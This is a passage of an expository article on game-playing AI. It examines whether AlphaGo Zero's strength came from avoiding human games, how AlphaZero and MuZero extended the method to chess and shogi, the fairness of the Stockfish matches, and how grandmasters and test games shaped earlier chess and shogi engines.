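
The program rediscovered these sequences without training on professional games, which suggests that they were good moves and not merely human habits. Its later switch suggests that at least some of them could be improved. ELF OpenGo showed a similar pattern. Its network's first choice matched professional moves about 46% of the time after less than a tenth of its training. The match rate then levelled off, although the program kept getting stronger.

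AlphaGo Zero learned *ladders* only late in training, although they are among the first tactics that human beginners learn. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and the other extends it by one stone each time. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach either the edge, where the group dies, or a friendly stone that saves it. Facebook AI (2019) notes that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. They can do so in a ladder because almost every move is forced.

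Ladders were very difficult for AlphaGo Zero, partly because they are long. The result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, and the search takes that stone into account only if it follows the right moves all the way there. Until the network has learned to give those moves high probabilities, the search is likely to simulate other moves instead. Tian and colleagues suspect that the type of network also contributes to the problem. The network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and they think it memorises particular ladders instead of learning the general pattern.

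Researchers tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. It generally improved but sometimes got worse again, and it still made mistakes near the end of training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Ladders were also among the program's weaknesses in its games against professionals, where its estimate of its chances sometimes dropped suddenly. The professionals gained an advantage in these games but could not keep it.

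## Was it the missing human data that made AlphaGo Zero stronger?

AlphaGo Zero was the strongest version of AlphaGo and the only one that never trained on human games. Its strength cannot be attributed to the missing human data alone, because DeepMind changed several things at once. Silver and Hassabis noted in their announcement that AlphaGo Zero also did without handcrafted features, rollouts, and separate policy and value networks.

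AlphaGo Zero proved that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as showing that "none of the human data was necessary". The claim that human games make a program worse is much stronger. DeepMind published two comparisons that bear on it, but neither isolates the effect of the human games.

### Imitation against self-play

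For the first comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on the amateur KGS games that the first AlphaGo had learned from. After three days, the network's first choice matched the human's move in 60.4% of the KGS test positions. They then tested both this network and AlphaGo Zero's on professional games from the GoKifu collection.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
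|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games (20 blocks) | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run (20 blocks) | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (40 blocks) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but worse at predicting who would win. (One sentence in DeepMind's manuscript has the second result the wrong way round, but the numbers in its table are clear.)

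The team also had the two programs play each other, both using search. The human-trained program was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this happened at about 20 hours and puts AlphaGo Zero's eventual lead at about 500 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 95%.

So the network that predicted expert moves better made the weaker player. A program that plays better than professionals has to choose a different move whenever they make a mistake, and each different move counts as a wrong prediction.

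Still, the two networks had very different training data. The human-trained network learned from 160,000 amateur games, with a single move treated as correct for each position. The self-play network learned from 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many, and its targets came from a search that improved throughout training. The experiment shows that self-play beat imitation of these particular human games, but not what would have happened if the human-trained network had gone on to learn from self-play.

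Silver and colleagues also suggested that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to imitate it. That ceiling can still be above the level of the human players, because a program can add search to what it has imitated. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes CrazyAra, a program for a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. CrazyAra learned from human games alone, 569,537 of them. If the paper's title is right, imitation plus search was enough to surpass the best human player. The program still did not match the best engines. Even a version with further training on engine games won three, drew one and lost six of its ten long games against Stockfish 10, a leading chess engine.

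### AlphaGo Master, which started from human games

AlphaGo Master provides a better comparison because it went through both imitation and self-play, with the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues rated it at 4,858, against 5,185 for the AlphaGo Zero of the 40-day run. The formula for expected scores turns this gap of 327 points into:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.152) ≈ 0.87

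In a separate match of 100 games, AlphaGo Zero won 89, close to the 87 predicted from the ratings. The ratings come from games in which each program ran on four TPUs and had five seconds per move. The match gave each player two hours, so AlphaGo Zero's advantage did not depend on fast play.

AlphaGo Zero was clearly the stronger program, but the human start was only one of the differences between them:

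- **Inputs:** Master's network also received the handcrafted features used in AlphaGo Lee.
- **Search:** Master still used rollouts.
- **Training:** Silver and colleagues did not publish Master's training time, number of games or network size, so nobody can compare them with those of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.
- **Tuning:** the team adjusted the settings of AlphaGo Zero's search before the 40-day run, using the network from the 3-day run. They did not describe how they tuned Master.

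We don't even know whether each of these differences helped or hurt Master. Handcrafted features may well have helped. In a test reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same rating without its Go-specific inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games. If Master's features helped it too, some other handicap must have been larger than 327 points. It could be starting from human games, but it could equally be the rollouts or a shorter training run.

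Master, which started from human games, achieved more than three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's rating gain over AlphaGo Lee. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger. Master also beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not limit it to human-level play.

### How much came from the network's design?

Silver and colleagues also tested the change in network design separately. They trained four networks on the last 2 million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two had the older design, a plain stack of 12 convolutional layers, which scan the board for local patterns. The other two had the newer residual design, with shortcuts between layers. Within each pair, one version used separate networks for policy and value, as AlphaGo Lee did, and the other combined them, as AlphaGo Zero did. All four then played using AlphaGo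 Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added roughly another 600. Each gain corresponds to an expected score of about 97% against the version without the change. Human games cannot explain either gain, because all four networks learned from the same self-play games.

Combining the networks helped partly by making the program faster, since it had to evaluate one network instead of two. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that a single network had to find a description of the position that served both purposes. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. The residual networks were also about three times as deep as the old ones, so the first 600 points reflect the combined effect of depth and shortcut connections.

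The newer network design also helped when trained on human data. On the KGS test games, the older 12-layer network predicted 55.9% of moves and the new one predicted 60.4%. If DeepMind had kept the human games and changed only the network, AlphaGo would very likely still have become much stronger.

The gains depend on the games used for training, and a better network also produces better games for the next round. Subtracting these 1,200 points from AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee therefore does not show how much the absence of human data contributed. But the experiment makes it hard to attribute the 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee mainly to that absence.

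### What human knowledge remained?

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but its designers still supplied the rules, the scoring, the shape of the board and its symmetries. The search used the rules to work out the position each move would produce. To exploit the symmetries, Silver and colleagues added rotated and reflected copies of each position to the training data, and had the search rotate or reflect positions at random before evaluating them. They also encoded the board from the point of view of the player to move, because the two colours follow the same rules apart from White's extra points.

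The rotations and reflections proved unnecessary. Silver and colleagues reported in their preliminary paper on AlphaZero that it learned Go without them and won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. But AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs, so using symmetry may still have saved AlphaGo Zero computation.

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that it did not. He divided the sources of intelligent behaviour into built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero had built-in representations and knowledge, which a true blank slate would lack, and more than the minimal algorithms a blank slate would have.

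Marcus's main example was tree search. Programmers wrote the procedure of considering a move, then the reply, then the reply to that into AlphaGo Zero, so the program did not discover it. They also chose convolutional layers, which look for the same pattern everywhere on the board, so the network did not have to learn each pattern separately at every location. Marcus also pointed out that ten of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors had worked on the first AlphaGo paper.

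Marcus contrasted this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no rules or tree search. He assumed that this program could not have learned top-level Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure its designers had added. He had no experiment to support the assumption, but AlphaGo Zero's rating, which dropped by more than 2,000 points without search, supports the conclusion.

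The paper's text also claims only that AlphaGo Zero had no knowledge of Go "beyond basic rules", which is narrower than its title. Tree search is compatible with that claim because a programmer who had never played Go could write the search, and it contains no information about whether a corner move is better than one in the centre. Marcus is right that the program was not a blank slate, but his argument concerns the design of learning systems and does not undermine the result about human games.

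Marcus also objected that the paper's conclusion omits the limits of the method. It does, but the technical section describes the approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". Marcus named almost the same class of games when he said where the method was likely to work.

Some of Marcus's more specific doubts have since been tested. He noted that AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for a different board size. KataGo later used one network for boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19, but only because its developer had designed the network and its training for this, which tends to support his general point. Marcus also said he would be "astonished" if a version without convolution, or something that served a similar purpose, learned as well with comparable training. In July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version to support transformers,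 which can directly relate any two points on the board. They describe the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. The project had not yet switched its self-play to transformers, so this does not show how well a transformer would do if it started from random play.

### Could other teams repeat the result?

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's code or its trained network, so other groups had to rebuild the program from the published description. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version, became superhuman after 9 days of a 16-day run. Its developers, Tian and colleagues, name four other open projects that learned without outside data. The best known, Leela Zero, ran on computers lent by volunteers.

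Leela Zero is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, bugs slowed its learning during the first 10–15% of the run, and at various points it trained on data from ELF's stronger networks. Those networks had not used human games either, so Leela Zero still used no human data, but it was no longer learning only from its own games.

KataGo reproduced the result with far less compute. It started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF. With both programs limited to 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

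The amount of compute DeepMind used for its own training is less certain. The KataGo paper puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years, while *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or about 171 TPU-years. On 5,000 TPUs, the run would take 3 days by the first estimate and 12.5 days by the second. KataGo needed far less compute than either estimate.

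KataGo's reduction in computation came partly from human understanding of Go. From the outcome of each game, AlphaGo Zero learned only who won, while KataGo also learned to predict the score and who would own each point of the board at the end. If a player loses because a group dies in one corner, comparing the predicted and actual ownership shows where the network misjudged the position. Without these extra targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same rating. This estimate comes from runs of only two days, but it suggests that knowledge of Go can greatly reduce the computation needed even when human games are unnecessary.

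### The experiment that would settle the question

These projects all started from random play, so they confirm that human games are unnecessary but don't show whether starting with them helps or hurts. A direct test would train identical networks on identical hardware, half starting from random weights and half from weights first trained on human games. All would then learn from self-play in the same way. Each version would need several runs, because ELF OpenGo's strength fluctuated considerably within a single run.

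If human games only save time, programs first trained on them would lead early, and programs trained without them would catch up. If they do lasting damage, the programs that used them would level off at a lower rating. No full-scale comparison of the two kinds of program seems to have been published for Go.

Learning from human games could in principle weaken a program permanently, because its network may give unusual moves too little probability for the search to try them. But AlphaGo Zero's method adds random noise to the searches during training, so a bias learned from people would have to persist through millions of games despite that noise.

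The possible benefit of human data also looks small, at least for a long run. AlphaGo Zero took about 20 hours to overtake the human-trained program, which was more than a quarter of its three-day run but would be only about 2% of its 40-day run. The 40-day run used a larger network that probably learned at a different pace, so the 2% figure is a rough estimate.

The closest controlled experiments gave programs a better start without using human games. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020) added search aids to the early phase of self-play, when the network's evaluations are still poor. These included rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Most of the aids made the programs stronger in three small board games, so a random start can be a handicap when training is short.

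### Human positions without human moves

KataGo's developers later returned to human games for a different purpose. A program that learns only from its own games gets little practice in positions that it never plays itself, and it may misjudge them badly if they come up against another opponent.

The most extreme example is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo's developer worked, reports that earlier programs almost completely failed to understand the problem. The developer therefore trained KataGo for another week on 28 GPUs and started about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem. Most of these positions came from variations in earlier human solutions, and some came from KataGo's own preferred lines.

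KataGo was given starting positions from the human solutions, but not the moves the analysts had recommended. In the last few days of training, it rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution and found three new moves along the main line. The best known human line had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo's analysis had White winning by 1 or 2. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, although the post does not claim that they solve the problem.

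The team then used the same idea in general training. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, human games and other outside sources supplied about 5–10% of the data, either as starting positions or as "hints". A hint marks a move that may be good but that the program might overlook, and makes the search examine it more deeply. The program still plays every training game itself, and it can reject the hinted move if the search finds nothing good in it.

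One aim was to improve KataGo's handling of the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner sequence. There is some evidence that the added positions mattered. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a study of how to defeat Go programs, reports that the old weakness appeared to return when a network trained for the study without those positions played a game against the professional Ryan Li.

The developers warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up in their own games. Someone who measured strength only by matches between versions of KataGo could therefore conclude that the human positions were useless or even harmful. The KataGo project says, however, that outside data is unnecessary for top-level play but seems to help slightly against some opponents and noticeably when people use the program to analyse their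 own games.

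## Did the same method work in chess and shogi?

In December 2017, less than two months after announcing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind reported that a more general version, AlphaZero, had beaten leading chess and shogi programs. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work in other games, because Go's rules suit AlphaGo Zero's network unusually well.

### Why Go was the easier fit

AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers suit Go because captures follow the same rule at every point and depend on neighbouring points. Chess and shogi fit less well, as Silver and colleagues explained in their preliminary paper on AlphaZero. A chess pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and it turns into a stronger piece only on the last row, so the same pattern can mean different things in different places. A queen can cross the board in one move, so distant squares matter. Chess and shogi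 games can also end in a draw.

The moves in chess and shogi are more complicated too. A Go player picks a point or passes, while a chess player picks a piece and a destination. Shogi players can also drop captured pieces back onto the board, which gives them about 80 to 120 legal moves per turn according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), compared with about 35 in chess.

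*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 for chess, 10^71 for shogi and 10^171 for Go. The method suited Go best even though Go has the most positions, so the number of positions does not explain the difference.

AlphaZero also faced stronger competition in chess than in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that nobody had found successful rules of thumb for evaluating Go positions, whereas programs built specifically for chess and shogi worked well. Chess programs had been superhuman for years. Those using Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search.

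### What DeepMind changed

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's training loop but estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1. Suppose one move leads to 30% wins, 40% draws and 30% losses, and another leads to 20% wins and 80% draws. The first has the higher chance of winning, but AlphaZero would prefer the second because its expected result is +0.2, compared with 0 for the first.

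The team also stopped rotating and reflecting positions, because pawns move in only one direction and a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. AlphaZero dropped the test matches that AlphaGo Zero's new networks had to win, and always generated games with the latest version of its network.

Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, with two exceptions. The first was the random noise added to help the search explore neglected moves. They set its parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. The second, given in their 2018 paper, was the schedule for reducing the size of the weight updates during training.

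AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game. Its designers supplied the rules, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. They also chose how to represent the board and the moves, although representing moves as a plain list gave almost the same final strength. AlphaZero had no piece values, opening book or endgame tables.

### The 2017 results

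In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. In shogi it played Elmo, the 2017 computer world champion, and in Go it played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Each match had 100 games, with one minute per move.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
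| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 40,000 | not given |
| Opponent's positions per second | 70 million | 35 million | not given |

The training times are short because DeepMind used many chips at once. It generated the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and trained the networks on 64 second-generation ones. A single first-generation chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. In the 2018 paper, the training time for Go is 13 days instead of 34 hours. Running 5,000 chips for 13 days takes about 1.56 million TPU-hours, which is close to the larger of the two published estimates of AlphaZero's computation.

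The version of AlphaZero that played the match had trained for the full nine hours. Doggers wrote in *AlphaZero Chess*, a report for Chess.com, that AlphaZero had won "after just four hours of self-training", but that was how long it took to overtake Stockfish in test games with one second per move.

AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish in chess, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Its lead over Elmo in shogi was about 400. AlphaZero played White in 25 of its 28 chess wins.

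Silver and colleagues made AlphaZero start from the 12 most popular human openings, and the results they report add up to 290 wins, 886 draws and 24 losses in 1,200 games. Seven of the losses came in 50 games as Black in one form of the Sicilian Defence. AlphaZero still won more games than it lost from every opening, and it had found all 12 by itself during training.

AlphaZero examined almost 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish, but its network's move probabilities let the search concentrate on a few promising lines. Silver and colleagues also suggested that a network's mistakes affect Monte Carlo tree search less because it averages many evaluations. If the network wrongly gives one of 100 positions a value of 1 instead of 0, the average rises by only 0.01. Alpha-beta search uses the best score available to each player at every move, so the same mistake can determine the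 value of the whole line. This may explain AlphaZero's success, but Stockfish later used a network successfully with alpha-beta search.

### Was the match against Stockfish fair?

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the match results "not particularly meaningful" in a comment that Pineta reproduced on the chess site Lichess in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He objected to the time limit and to Stockfish's settings. Its developers had put a lot of work into making the program recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, which is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported a similar objection, that most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game.

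Critics also thought Stockfish had too little memory for its *hash table*, where an engine stores positions it has already examined so that it does not have to repeat the work. The table was one gigabyte. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish would examine about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, which leaves about a quarter of a byte for each.

A test in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* gives some idea of how much Stockfish's limited memory mattered in DeepMind's match. Two copies of Stockfish played 1,000 fast games, one with 1 megabyte of memory and the other with 128. The copy with less memory had about a third of a byte per position, a shortage similar in proportion to the one in DeepMind's match. It scored 483.5 points, a disadvantage of about 11 Elo points. It also took 24% longer per move, so the disadvantage would probably have been larger with equal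 time. Still, the test suggests that memory alone does not account for a lead of 100 Elo points.

The difference in hardware is harder to assess. A forum post titled *Alpha Zero* put the speed of Google's TPUs at 50 to 100 trillion operations per second, against at most about 1 trillion for Stockfish's hardware. But these are different kinds of operations, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. The match compared two complete systems, each on hardware that suited it, so it could not show which would win with equal computing power.

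### The 2018 rematch

DeepMind addressed most of the other objections in the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each player now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the engine championship. According to ChessBase's *the full alphazero paper is published at long last*, it also had 32 gigabytes of hash memory and tables of solved endgames.

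AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6, for a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. This is roughly half its lead in 2017, so the critics may have been right that the original conditions exaggerated its advantage. But longer games between strong engines also tend to produce more draws, which would reduce the lead even if the first match had been fair.

The team ran further matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and with games starting from the openings used in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won every match. It also beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which is similar to running AlphaZero on hardware ten times slower. This result weakens the hardware objection but does not cover the fiftyfold or greater difference claimed in the forum post.

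DeepMind ran these matches itself and, as ChessBase noted, published only 210 of the games. The website chess24 reported that critics had questioned only how Stockfish was treated, not the scientific achievement. The rematch made it hard to argue that AlphaZero had won only because of the conditions.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo in the rematch. It also won by a wide margin under the faster time limits of the 2017 computer championship and against another strong program, Aperyqhapaq. It won 46% of its games against Elmo even with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

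### How shogi programs had learned from professionals

Shogi programs had relied on human games much more directly than chess engines. Because captured pieces return to the board, a material lead matters less than in chess, and a good evaluation is harder to write by hand. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), shogi programs reached only amateur level until Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, wrote Bonanza in his spare time. Bonanza won the computer world championship in 2006.

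Bonanza learned its evaluation from expert games. The principle, as Kaneko and Yamaguchi put it in *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi*, is to adjust the evaluation until the human's move scores higher than the other legal moves. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, describe a later version of the method. The program makes a short search after the expert's move and after each alternative, then calculates a penalty for each comparison:

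T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.0273x))

Here x is the score of the expert's move minus the score of the alternative. The penalty is 0.06 if the expert's move scores 100 points higher, a little less than the value of a pawn, and 0.94 if it scores 100 points lower. The training procedure adds up the penalties, changes each weight by a small step that should reduce the total, and repeats.

The first AlphaGo's policy network imitated human moves directly. Bonanza instead learned an evaluation that would lead an alpha-beta search to choose those moves.

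Hoki and Kaneko used 48,566 shogi games, more than 30,000 of them between professionals, to set over 40 million weights in a program's evaluation function. Most of the weights scored the position of a king together with two other pieces. People had chosen these features, but there were too many weights to tune by hand. The trained program's move matched the expert's in 37% of test positions. Other developers adopted the approach, and from 2009 to 2013 no program with a conventional handcrafted evaluation finished in the top five of the world championship.

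The program played better when it learned from the games of stronger players, so this approach depended on a supply of strong human players. Hoki and Kaneko trained versions of the program on equally large collections of online amateur games and had them play the version trained on expert games. The version trained on the weakest amateurs' games won 33% of its games, while those trained on the two strongest groups' games won 42–43%.

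AlphaZero learned shogi without human game records, which had transformed the leading shogi programs. Its victory over Elmo did not directly test self-play against imitation of human play, though. The title of a paper listed by the Chessprogramming wiki indicates that researchers were already training shogi evaluations on computer-generated positions and moves by 2013, four years before Elmo appeared.

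### MuZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, replaced them inside the search with a model that it learned from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divided the network into three functions:

- **Representation:** s₀ = h(observations) turns the board and its recent history into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
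- **Dynamics:** r, s′ = g(s, a) takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction:** p, v = f(s) gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies g three times without working out the actual board. Training starts from a position in a finished game and applies g to the next five moves played. After each move, it compares the predictions with the search's move probabilities, the result of the game and any reward. The hidden state only has to lead to accurate predictions, so it does not need to describe the pieces.

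MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games, where AlphaZero's kind of search would have needed a simulator of each game.

The rules still shaped the games MuZero learned from, although the paper's abstract describes the board-game results as achieved "without any knowledge of the game rules". The game environment carried out each move, determined the winner and supplied the list of legal moves in the current position. MuZero had no such list deeper in its search, but it soon learned to give illegal moves little probability because they never occurred in its games. It no longer needed a simulator to look ahead, but it still needed a real game to play and an automatic check of who had won.

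## What did grandmasters build into chess engines?

Before AlphaZero, strong players often helped write the formulas that chess engines used to evaluate positions. Over time, developers came to use statistical tests to make many of the decisions that experts had made, well before neural networks replaced the formulas.

### A handcrafted evaluation, step by step

The basic design goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon and *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The Chessprogramming wiki gives his formula as:

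f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(D − D′ + S − S′ + I − I′) + 0.1(M − M′) + …

The plain letters are counts for White, and the letters with a prime are counts for Black. The first six stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D is the number of doubled pawns (two on the same file, or column), I is the number of isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file), and S is the number of pawns that can't safely advance. M is the number of legal moves, a measure of mobility. The king's weight of 200 makes losing it worse than anything else. The dots stand for other features, such as king safety.

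Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on e3, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on b8 and pawns on a7, b7, c7, e6, g7 and h7. The table uses Shannon's weights, plus an invented 0.2 for each pawn directly in front of the king.

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
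| Legal moves | 21 | 17 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Pawns in front of the king | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **+1.1** |

The formula puts White about one pawn ahead, but White can win a knight. The rook gives check on d8, the black king's only legal move is to f7, and the rook then takes the knight on b8. An engine finds this by searching three moves ahead and applying the formula to the final position, where White's material lead is three points larger.

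Shannon knew his formula was only approximate. Course notes from the University of Vermont quote him as doubting that anyone would ever find a simple and exact one for chess.

Programmers usually chose the features and then spent years adjusting the weights by hand. They changed a weight, played games against other programs and tried to judge whether the change had helped. Larry Kaufman, a strong player who worked on several engines, explained a common refinement in a question-and-answer session for the publisher Quality Chess. Each feature has one weight for a full board and another for a board with only kings and pawns, and the engine interpolates between them. If a knight is worth 4 pawns on a full board and 3 at the other extreme, it is worth 3.5 when half the material is gone.

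### What Deep Blue's grandmasters contributed

The version of Deep Blue that beat Kasparov in 1997 evaluated positions using about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, and others described complicated patterns. IBM's team set most of their weights by hand. Special chips calculated the evaluation, which helped the machine search 200 million positions per second.

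Putting the evaluation in hardware made it fast but hard to extend. The chips in Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought 2, lacked some features that the team considered important, so the team added them in software, even though this slowed the machine and caused errors in its search.

After Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, the team made new chips and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. He worked full-time from August 1996 on testing and developing Deep Blue's chess knowledge, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Benjamin and Murray Campbell, one of the machine's developers, entered many human strategies into the software, according to the photograph caption in the Computer History Museum's *Murray Campbell and Joel Benjamin in Deep Blue project office* (1997). A grandmaster testing a program has an easier task than Samuel's checkers experts did, because he can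 point to a bad move and ask what was left out of the formula.

Benjamin also prepared most of the *opening book*, with help from the grandmasters Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. An opening book is a list of positions with recommended moves, which the machine plays without searching. Deep Blue's book had only a few thousand positions because good books take a lot of expert work.

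To cover more positions, the team built an "extended book" automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. For several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves of these games, a formula rated the moves that grandmasters had played. A move got a better rating if:

- grandmasters had played it often, both in total and compared with the alternatives;
- the players were strong, or had played it recently;
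- it had led to good results;
- commentators had praised it.

Deep Blue added the rating to the move's search score as a bonus or penalty. The largest bonuses were worth half a pawn, so Deep Blue could still reject a move that grandmasters liked if another scored much higher in the search. But when a bonus was unusually large, the machine could play the move without searching.

Deep Blue won the second game of the 1997 match. Its first nine moves came from the opening book, and the next eight came automatically from the extended book. It searched for its 18th and 19th moves, with the extended book adding bonuses of 0.17 and 0.09 pawns to the moves it chose. Kasparov then played a new move, and the extended book no longer applied.

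Deep Blue used demonstration data, but mainly in the opening. The team also tried to tune the evaluation so that a short search would predict as many grandmaster moves as possible, much as Bonanza later did in shogi. This was very difficult because the evaluation had so many weights. The team said the attempt gave them insight and guidance, but they continued to tune the evaluation by hand.

Deep Blue won the match by 3.5 to 2.5, but both its hardware and its chess knowledge had changed since the version that lost in 1996, so the result does not show how much the grandmasters' work contributed.

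### Larry Kaufman, Rybka and Komodo

For a 1999 article, Kaufman had already used human games to check what chess books taught about the value of the pieces. He started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2,300, roughly master level. He then found games where the two sides had different pieces, such as a rook against a knight, and measured how much better or worse the players did than their ratings predicted. The difference had to last three full moves, which excluded most temporary gains in the middle of an exchange. He compared cases that differed by one pawn so that he could express the results in pawns.

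He found that a single bishop and a knight were worth the same to within a fiftieth of a pawn, and that having both bishops added half a pawn. A rook was worth an average of 1.75 pawns more than a knight or a single bishop, and slightly more than 2 pawns more once the queens and one pair of rooks were gone.

In the worked position, White has a rook against a knight and two extra pawns. Shannon's weights make this equal. Kaufman's average puts White a quarter of a pawn behind, but his figure for positions with the queens and one pair of rooks off the board puts White slightly ahead. Fixed piece values can't capture this difference. Kaufman acknowledged that his restrictions did not remove every bias, and his numbers reflect games between people, including their mistakes.

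Kaufman later worked on the engine Rybka with its creator, Vasik Rajlich. *The New Chess World Champion* credits his method of tuning the evaluation through test games with helping create "a big leap in strength" between versions 2.3.1 and 3. This work also changed his mind about some of his rules. He told Quality Chess that his weights for typical features had been "sometimes pretty far off". Having fewer separate groups of pawns, for example, was a much smaller advantage than he had thought.

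Kaufman became a grandmaster in 2008, then joined Don Dailey to develop Komodo. Its evaluation combined automated tuning with Kaufman's judgement. According to ChessBase, the team reasoned that weights set entirely by automated tuning contain considerable random error, which human judgement can reduce. This is plausible, since a grandmaster can spot a weight that makes no sense, but the team did not publish a comparison of Komodo with and without his corrections.

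Komodo, which had a grandmaster's input, met Stockfish, whose developers relied more heavily on test games, in three successive finals of the main engine championship. Komodo won the first, in 2013, Stockfish won the second, and Komodo won the third by 33.5 to 30.5. That was a lead of only about 16 Elo points, and just 11 of the 64 games had a winner. The engines also had different search methods, so these results can't show whether having a grandmaster gave Komodo an advantage, only that an engine with a grandmaster's input could compete with the best of its rivals.

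### How test games replaced expert judgement

Stockfish's developers were already using games to set weights before they had a large testing network. Joona Kiiski, one of the engine's original developers, described the method under his forum name, zamar, in *Stockfish's tuning method*. Suppose a weight is 100. The procedure plays a very fast game between a version of Stockfish with the weight at 80 and another with the weight at 120. If the second version wins, the weight moves slightly towards 120:

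100 + 0.002 × (120 − 100) = 100.04

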